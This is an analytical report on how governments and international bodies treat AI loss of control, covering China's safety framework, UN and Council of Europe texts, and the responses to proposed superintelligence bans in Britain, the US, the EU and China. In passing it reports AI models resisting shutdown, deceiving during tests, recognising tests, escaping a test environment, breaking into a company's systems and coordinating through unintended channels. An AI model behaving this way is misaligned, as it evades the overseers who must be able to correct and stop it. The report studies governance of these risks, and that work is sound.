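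China already has something like a licence for chatbots, and officials can keep a chatbot off the market. They could use the same procedure to keep out models that resist being shut down. The review would still miss systems that a company used only internally, and it would come after training. But China would need far fewer new rules and procedures than Europe or the United States would.

China has been slow to pass new AI laws. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written before version 3.0 of the framework, says the regulator did not hurry to issue new binding law after its generative AI rules and instead kept its influence through the yearly framework. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI but no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In August 2026, however,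 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, said China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

### What the government promotes in the meantime

TC260's framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority", ahead of its warnings about catastrophe. The "AI+" plan and the May 2026 Opinions on agents have the same emphasis. CAICT describes the plan's intended result as a flywheel in which innovation and use drive each other.

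Competition adds to the pressure. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke also reports that Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. If Qian is right, Chinese laboratories are contributing to the trend that version 3.0 warns about.

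In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) and to preventing its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's language models. The Politburo's statement did not define the term or set a date, so it is weak evidence that the state plans to build a system that matches people at everything, and stronger evidence that the leadership does not object to AI being general. Companies have been more open about their aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named AGI as the company's goal, and recently co-wrote a paper warning that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways.

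The senses of "controllable" conflict most directly over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Version 1.0 recommended open-source AI to strengthen the supply chain, because nobody can cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded, but for the same reason nobody can recall it. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

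There is already evidence of this risk. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Openness also helps defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack because the more restricted American models were less useful. A government that put control of powerful AI above all else would still have to ask whether such benefits justify releasing models it can never take back.

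### Openness to limits, or confidence in control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. In a memo last updated in October 2026, it takes these statements as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". If Beijing does want to coordinate, the common objection that China would never accept limits is much weaker.

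Much evidence supports this reading. Chinese officials have raised the subject for years, at increasingly senior levels. Version 3.0 describes the same behaviour that worries Western safety researchers, including resistance to shutdown and deception during tests. Some influential Chinese scientists go further than the government. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, has warned of "existential risks" from AI, and Yi Zeng, another leader of the institute, signed the 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments.

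The Communist Party also has its own reason to want controllable AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, one of its fears is that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". A government so concerned about domestic rivals for power is unlikely to welcome an AI that could become one.

MIRI's memo is a selection of quotations, though, and leaves out much of their context. It omits the Initiative's section on equal rights to develop AI and the framework's emphasis on innovation. A desire to coordinate also does not imply a willingness to accept limits, since countries can coordinate on standards, warnings or help for poorer states without stopping anyone's research.

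The other reading is that Beijing takes the risk seriously and expects to manage it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a version of the same Reuters story, reports that most Chinese policymakers see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". Reuters describes the government as considering loss of control serious enough to plan for. Sheehan and Singer reach a similar judgment about version 2.0. They think China hopes technical standards and tests will make heavy new regulation unnecessary, and that it gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

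One influential state-affiliated think tank made this ranking explicit. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank accepted in a report that AGI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The report predates version 3.0, and events in 2026 may have changed some minds.

How to interpret the framework depends heavily on its intended audience. Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, because TC260 launched it at China's cybersecurity week and it quickly led to domestic standards. Thorbecke believes the English text of version 3.0 was clearly meant for Western readers. The existence of a translation is weak evidence that version 3.0 was aimed at the West, because the two earlier versions also had one. The release date, ten days before Xi met President Trump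 in Washington, is also weak evidence, because the framework comes out every September.

If the domestic interpretation is right, the warnings are more credible, because officials writing instructions for their own regulators have little reason to invent a danger. An international agreement is also less likely, because officials who tell Chinese regulators how to manage AI probably think they can manage it.

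Beijing's reaction to American warnings fits the second reading better. When Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees appeals to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

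This is not conclusive either, because a government can reject a rival company's request to slow down and still accept a treaty that binds both sides equally. No American government has offered such a treaty, so nobody has tested whether China would accept one.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Another speech about human control would do little to show which reading is right, because we would expect more of them under either. Decisions that required China to give something up would be more useful evidence.

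The expected AI law could provide evidence of what officials mean by controllable AI. If it set a numerical value for the registration threshold in version 1.0 and let officials block companies from training models above it, it would place a real burden on Chinese companies for the sake of control. If it only required companies to register and submit test results, that would be consistent with a government that believes it can manage whatever its companies build. The grading standard could provide similar evidence on a smaller scale, if a high level of intelligence were enough to trigger the strictest measures even for a system with very few users.

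Open-weight releases are another test case. So far China has gained influence and independence from them. If the government ordered a leading model withheld because it had resisted shutdown or escaped from a test, that would show that human control could outweigh those benefits. Stopping a release purely for its political content would be evidence only about the second sense of "controllable".

Talks with the United States might clarify what Chinese officials mean, although September's summit settled little. Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that the Chinese summary mentioned continuing a dialogue and jointly preventing AI's "misuse and abuse". Misuse is something people do with AI, so an agreement to prevent it would not limit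 the systems themselves.

The two leaders did agree on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). But Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. If Beijing used the new channel to volunteer details of an escape by a Chinese model, that would be some evidence for MIRI's reading, because Beijing would be treating loss of control as a shared problem even though the disclosure would somewhat hurt its companies' reputation. A proposal for equal limits on training, with inspectors in Chinese data centres, would be far stronger evidence.

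A country that is behind in AI gains from any limit on the leader, so its support for limits is hard to interpret. China's support would be much more convincing if it were ahead.

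## United Nations and treaty statements on human control

Nearly every government has endorsed at least one text that calls for human oversight of AI. Most of these texts are soft law, and the only treaty among them is not in force. Several discourage particular uses of AI, but none calls for states to refrain from building a particular kind of system. The bluntest recent warnings about loss of control have come from a United Nations scientific panel, which cannot bind governments.

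### UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. All 193 members at the time supported it, but the United States was not then a member. The Recommendation states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", a provision the Montreal AI Ethics Institute includes in its summary.

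The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, and some are easy to defend. A fully automatic defibrillator decides whether to shock a patient's heart, and few people would want it to wait for a doctor. The Recommendation also accepts that people may choose to cede control to AI "in limited contexts", so long as they remain responsible for the result. A hospital would probably break the rule if it let software decide which patients got the last intensive care beds, but not if the software ranked the patients for a doctor, even one who always accepted the ranking.

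UNESCO's members also agreed that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". Four American states have since written this position into law. UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) overstates the Recommendation's force when it says the text "explicitly bans" AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, because a UNESCO recommendation cannot ban anything. Members must report on what they have done about it, but they can choose to do very little. UNESCO describes the text as anticipating "moral obligations yet to be codified". The Recommendation sets no limit on how capable or autonomous an AI system may become.

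### Oversight in two General Assembly texts

The UN General Assembly adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265) without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024). The resolution encourages states to promote "human oversight", for example by having people review automated decisions or by offering a human alternative. This provision addresses unfair automated decisions, as does Article 22 of the GDPR.

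The resolution is not binding. Its adoption without a vote shows that no country objected strongly enough to demand one, but it is weak evidence that all countries intend to act on it.

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* in September 2024. In it they recognise the need "to ensure human oversight of technology" in ways that advance development and human rights. A later paragraph, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, commits them to promote "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems". The Compact has no equivalent of the five abilities that Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists for human overseers, so a government could meet this commitment with anything from a strict law to non-binding guidance.

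Both texts cover only non-military AI, and the Assembly has dealt with weapons and nuclear command in separate resolutions. The Compact is also not binding, but governments promised in it to create a scientific panel and a regular conference on AI.

### A treaty with one party

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The organisation's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes it as the first binding international treaty in the field.

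Article 8 requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. It does not specify that a person must be able to stop or overrule a system. The convention exempts national defence and lets states leave out activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

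Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so a company that already complies with the Act should notice little difference.

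The convention has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China or Russia. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. Under Council of Europe rules, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and then a wait of more than three months. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Even if four more countries had ratified in early December, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

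The United States signed the treaty during the Biden administration. Signing obliges a country not to undermine a treaty's purpose while it considers ratification, but does not require it to carry out the treaty.

### The scientific panel on loss of control

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the two bodies promised in the Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Assembly did not reach consensus on the panel's members, whom it approved in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

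The panel published its first findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report calls AI agents a "governance step change" and concludes that the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. Like China's latest safety framework, it cites behaviours such as resistance to shutdown and the ability to recognise a test, which makes test results less reliable.

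The panel also describes the use of AI to speed up AI research, the process that most worries Aguirre. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect AI's contribution to research to speed up progress further. The panel thinks this would make loss of control more likely. It says little about superintelligence by name.

The panel sees "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey their instructions. If the panel is right, nobody today could give the guarantee of control that Aguirre's licences require for systems in the triple intersection. The panel also finds that systems built for a single task are easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose ones. A diagnostic tool, for instance, fits existing rules for medical devices. This finding supports the preference for narrow tools in tool-only proposals, though on practical grounds that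 Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept.

The panel also found that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when a person should intervene and whether an action can be reversed. It adds that putting a reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the outcome, and that people should concentrate on work that involves high uncertainty, ethical judgment or results that machines cannot check. Without such a measure, there is no good way to tell whether a government has provided the "robust" oversight it promised in the Compact.

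The panel wants rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". These are fairly ordinary rules, and the panel proposes no ban or licence, though the quoted words alone could be read as a call for tool-only AI. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its report does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

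### What 163 countries discussed in Geneva

The other new body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual conference open to every member state. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

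Human oversight was one of the themes in the resolution that set up the Dialogue. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the two co-chairs, called for "meaningful human oversight" in remarks that IT-Online (2026) reported. But the co-chairs saw agreement emerging mainly on other subjects. A digest of their summary from the UN's digital technology office, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four:

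- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular
- the need for international cooperation.

This list does not include loss of control or superintelligence. The four points are the co-chairs' interpretation of the discussion and do not bind any country.

The list makes sense given which countries took part. According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most of the other delegations came from countries that could not train a frontier model, and their immediate problem is getting access to AI at all. A cap on the most powerful systems would restrict these countries little in the short run, but they might suspect that it would keep them dependent on the two countries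 that already have such systems. China has addressed this worry in its UN proposals by stressing equal rights to develop AI.

### Appeals by the Secretary-General

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been more direct than the member states. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the goal was to make human control "a technical reality", not a slogan. When he opened the Geneva conference, he said the question was whether countries would govern AI together "or let it govern us", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). He also warned of an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent", as UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) reports.

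He told governments "Do not wait" at the launch of the panel's findings. He argued in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if countries put off agreeing on common rules.

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can draw governments' attention to a danger, but cannot make rules for them. In 2023 Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but member states did not produce one. His speeches on civilian AI also have no legal force. The panel and the Dialogue exist because member states created them.

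### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also issued declarations at a series of AI summits outside the UN. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was largely about the dangers of the most advanced models.

| Summit | Who signed | Wording related to control | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No participating country |
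| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks if models can or tend to "evade human oversight" | China, which took part |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | AI should be "human-centric" | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | None of the leading AI powers |

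None of these declarations is binding. The wording on control was most specific in Seoul, where ministers mentioned deception and models that copy themselves without human approval. It became vaguer as the summits grew and their hosts turned to economic development and access, even as AI agents became much more capable.

Britain and the United States gave reasons other than opposition to human control for refusing to sign the Paris statement. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, and apparently wanted it to say more about serious risks. Vice President JD Vance, who represented the United States, wanted fewer rules and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

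### The difference between using and building

Two of the texts address stopping or banning some uses of AI. Resolution 78/265 calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. Article 16 of the Council of Europe's convention requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

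A supporter of tool-only AI could reasonably read the resolution to mean that states should refrain from using a superintelligence if nobody can control it, because nobody could then promise to operate it within human rights law. This reading covers a kind of system as well as a particular use. But it would not stop a company from training such a system and studying it in a laboratory, and each government would decide for itself whether a system fitted the description. Under the convention, a government could fully comply with Article 16 by assessing whether a ban is needed and concluding that it is not.

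Companies came closest to promising not to build some AI systems. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The promise is voluntary. The governments at the summit made no similar promise about what they would allow.

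### Orbiting weapons and cloned babies

Defenders of declarations reply that binding rules often begin as non-binding ones, as happened in space law. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. Less than four years later, the Outer Space Treaty made this request binding, and both the United States and the Soviet Union ratified it. The case is encouraging for supporters of tool-only AI because the two countries best able to build orbital nuclear weapons gave them up in advance.

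By contrast, the attempt to ban human cloning by treaty failed. UNESCO's members declared in 1997 that reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby, "shall not be permitted". France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against it in 2001, and hardly any government defended the practice. But the United States and others wanted the treaty to forbid cloning embryos for medical research as well, which Britain and several other countries refused to accept. In 2005 the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. No worldwide treaty has followed, although many countries have banned reproductive cloning by national law.

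The Assembly's 1963 request was clear about what states should not do, and both superpowers had already said they did not intend to do it. The current texts on AI contain no such prohibition for a treaty to make binding, and the leading American and Chinese companies are racing to build more capable systems with their governments' encouragement. Defining what to prohibit would also be harder than it was for cloning, because a cloned baby is easy to recognise, while governments would have to agree on how much autonomy, generality and capability makes a system more than a tool.

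## How governments have answered calls to forbid superintelligence

In September 2026 a British MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government refused. No other government has had to respond so directly to a call for a ban, which is the central demand of a tool-only program. President Trump's comments on AI risk softened during the autumn, but he still opposes strong regulation. The European Commission wants to slow the development of the most advanced models, and China wants better measures against loss of control, but neither has endorsed a ban.

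### ControlAI's bill

On 8 September, Alex Sobel, an MP from the governing Labour Party who has no post in the government, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

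The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system, punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also restrict and monitor the steps leading to one, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

Its definition of superintelligence covers a system that could seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition does not mention human intelligence or require all three of Aguirre's properties, though a system that could outmanoeuvre a government would probably have them. A narrow hacking program that could disable the police and the armed forces might also qualify, but few people would call it superintelligent.

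Timing is a harder problem because nobody can test a system before it exists to see whether it could overpower the authorities, and testing it afterwards might be dangerous. The rules on earlier steps would therefore probably matter more in practice than the ban. Aguirre avoids some of this problem by starting with computation, which officials can count in advance.

The bill clearly reflects tool-only thinking. Sobel told the House of Commons that superintelligent AI "would not be a tool that we can leverage" and that nobody knows how to control it. He contrasted it with AI that promises benefits for science and medicine, which he does not want to ban.

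Three days later, ControlAI published the letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service, as Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. They asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement in 2027.

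The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its general principles, was scheduled for 13 November, but bills of this kind very rarely become law without the government's support. Sobel has since written that more than 125 parliamentarians, out of about 1,400, support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Supporting such rules is a weaker commitment than supporting a ban.

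### The British government's reasons

UK ministers do not deny that superintelligence is possible. In February, a government spokesman told the House of Lords that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, explained the government's approach in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement from the day before Sobel introduced the bill. It covers the summer's incidents with AI agents, including one in which hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through unintended channels. Narayan warned of a significant risk to public safety if AI's abilities advance faster than the techniques for controlling it.

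But Narayan treated the incidents mainly as security failures. They happened during testing, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and he thought that existing security measures and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. The remedies he listed follow from this diagnosis and include security guidance, a bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks, and £115 million for two programmes, one on the biological risks of AI and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

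Stewart Wood gave another part of the government's explanation on 28 September, in reply to Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter. Goldsmith had asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. Wood answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". For example, the financial regulator is responsible for AI in banks. Wood added that Britain shares information about advanced models with other governments' testing bodies, but did not mention a ban or a treaty.

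Regulating AI according to its use works reasonably well for tools, since the same model can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital. It barely addresses a system that could do harm before anyone has put it to use. An opposition peer had made this objection in January, arguing that regulators cannot control the uses of something more intelligent than they are.

That exchange was part of a Lords debate on an international moratorium, held before Burnham became prime minister. Parallel Parliament reproduces the arguments, several of which came from people who took the danger seriously:

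- Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, thought that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He preferred a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI, including whether to force companies to submit their models for testing.
- Pauline Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would obstruct it while Trump was president.
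- Nick Markham, another Conservative, objected to a one-sided moratorium that would leave North Korea or terrorists free to continue. He argued that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons.
- Philip Hunt, the Labour peer who had called the debate, replied in advance to this kind of pessimism. Countries had agreed on nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times, and Britain had limited research on human embryos to 14 days when scientists could keep them alive for only two.

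Markham's objection applies more strongly to Sobel's bill than to Hunt's proposal, because the bill would bind British laboratories before any treaty existed. His claim about secrecy is weaker, at least while training the most advanced models takes a huge number of chips, which a terrorist group would struggle to buy or hide.

Britain limited embryo research to 14 days before scientists could keep embryos alive that long in the lab, which makes the rule a useful precedent. But a 14-day limit is easy to measure, and it did not stop any research then under way, whereas several leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence.

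The minister in that debate, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said that AI must remain "secure and controllable" and that Britain would be safest as a global leader in developing and using it. She did not say whether the government favoured a moratorium. The government had to give a clearer answer eight months later, in response to Sobel's bill, but its reasoning had changed little.

Despite the refusal, Narayan told a Commons committee in a letter on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Taken literally, this includes a ban, although ministers often use such language to avoid committing themselves. Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement in a Commons debate in October, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in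 Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026).

### Burnham's "line in the sand"

On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham sounded much more like the people whose bill his government had rejected. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", after which it might improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

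His proposals appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

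Burnham has partly granted the second of the September letter's two requests to him by putting AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. However, the signatories wanted an agreement against superintelligence, and the announced guardrails do not include a ban.

The first guardrail could still become a ban on superintelligence if it strictly requires control and nobody can make a superintelligence do what people want. Whether it does depends on when a developer has to meet the requirement, who judges the evidence, and what happens if the developer fails.

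Suppose a laboratory in London plans to train a model that could do all the laboratory's research without people, and can't show that the model would obey an order to shut down. Under the current approach, probably no regulator would have a clear role until someone used the model in a bank or a hospital. Under the guardrails, the laboratory would have to tell the government about the risk and let experts examine its precautions. The experts might well conclude that the laboratory could not meet the first guardrail, but Burnham has not said whether it would have to stop if so. Under Sobel's bill, the training would be a crime if the model fitted the definition, and the bill's rules on earlier steps might stop the project sooner.

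Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards set out when developers should stop, the compact would be closer to a tool-only program than any summit declaration since 2023.

The institute has also weakened the government's case against the bill. At Burnham's request, it published its own letter to him, which Self (2026) quotes in *Burnham*. In it, the institute warns that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems. It adds that clear signs of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

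Narayan may have been right in September that ordinary security would have contained that summer's agents. The institute's letter is about future systems, the ones Sobel wants to ban, and it gives a reason to act before the evidence is complete. But the letter describes its authors as "highly uncertain" and does not recommend a ban. A minister could agree with all of it and still prefer testing and standards to a ban.

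### President Trump from "hoax" to "guardrails"

The American government's position comes mainly from Trump's own remarks, which changed noticeably in two months:

- **14 September:** Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- **22 September:** At the UN General Assembly, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*.
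- **4 October:** He announced a task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported.
- **Early November:** "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
- **19 November:** He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

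By November Trump had stopped dismissing the whole subject and accepted that AI needs some management, but he had not moved towards prohibiting superintelligence. His administration had also asked Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development.

Trump's remark about winning superintelligence may have meant only that the country with the best AI wins. He said in the same speech that he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". This makes the remark weaker evidence than it first appears of a US intention to build what a tool-only program would forbid. The name of the task force probably reflects the same habit, and is not enough to tell whether the force is supposed to build superintelligence, prevent it or simply deal with AI.

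Trump's condition about China implies that he objects to falling behind, which in principle leaves room for a treaty that limits both countries equally. But he has also rejected international control of AI, and any such treaty would need inspectors or some other way to check that China complied.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, shows what a tool-only law might contain. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules, and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, Schlangen (2026) objects that this provision could cover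 existing systems, since the sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate such research.

Two legislators wrote the bill, which conflicts with the president's position. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026). Hoping to attract Republican votes, Casar has also suggested a shorter bill against self-improving AI, the danger Burnham described.

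The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Republican Senator John Kennedy failed to advance a milder proposal, his AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. A single senator can block a bill under this procedure, so the failure is weak evidence of how many would vote for it.

### Slower development in Brussels

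European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen came closer to the campaigners' position than Trump did. In her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, she called for "pacing" the development of the most advanced models because of their potential for disruption. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Britain, Canada and other countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

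Pacing AI development can still end in superintelligence. It would give researchers more time to work out how to control such systems, which is one purpose of a tool-only program, but a tool-only program would also make developers wait if that work failed. Von der Leyen's method is also gentle. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that the EU will bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities can help them set the pace, so the companies would presumably still decide how fast to go.

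The Commission has not suggested that it needs new powers either. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the EU's existing AI rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That view is defensible for agents that have already caused trouble, because the Commission can demand documents and have models withdrawn from sale. It is less convincing for superintelligence, which might do damage before it goes on sale.

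Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to von der Leyen's speech. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). The EU can bar a model from its market of some 450 million people, which gives it some influence over American companies, but it cannot order a company in California to stop training one.

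### China's reply to calls for a slowdown

That same week, China's foreign ministry responded to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had all called on AI companies to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. On 14 September the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only obstruct good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

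Guo was milder the next day in remarks published by the business news outlet Yicai. He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. He repeated that China gives equal weight to development and security and wants AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. He argued that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should be the main forum.

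Neither reply addresses a ban, because the companies had asked for a slowdown. Guo objected mostly to who was proposing limits and why. A Chinese official could have given these replies whether they opposed all limits on AI or would accept one negotiated at the UN.

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the ministry said it respected the American term "superintelligence" and would look for common ground, according to China Radio International's Korean service. Trump had just adopted the word as a name for AI in general, so the ministry was probably being polite about vocabulary rather than signalling openness to talks on superintelligence.

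### No endorsement of a ban

As of early December 2026, no government, national parliament or regional body is known to have endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence. This is based on a search of official documents and news reports on Britain, the United States, the European Commission and China. The search did not check other countries one by one, so it could have missed an endorsement by a smaller state.

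The reasons for refusing partly depend on one another. Trump doesn't want to fall behind China, British opponents of a moratorium expect the United States to obstruct it, and China says a few countries cannot settle the matter alone. Each objection would be much weaker if the other governments agreed to the same limit. This is why both Sobel's bill and the American one would require their governments to seek an international ban.

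An agreement would not resolve other objections, because governments would still have to define superintelligence, detect violations and give up whatever benefits they expect from it. Britain's G20 presidency will at least bring the United States, China and the EU into the same negotiations in 2027, although Burnham has so far proposed discussing only the guardrails.
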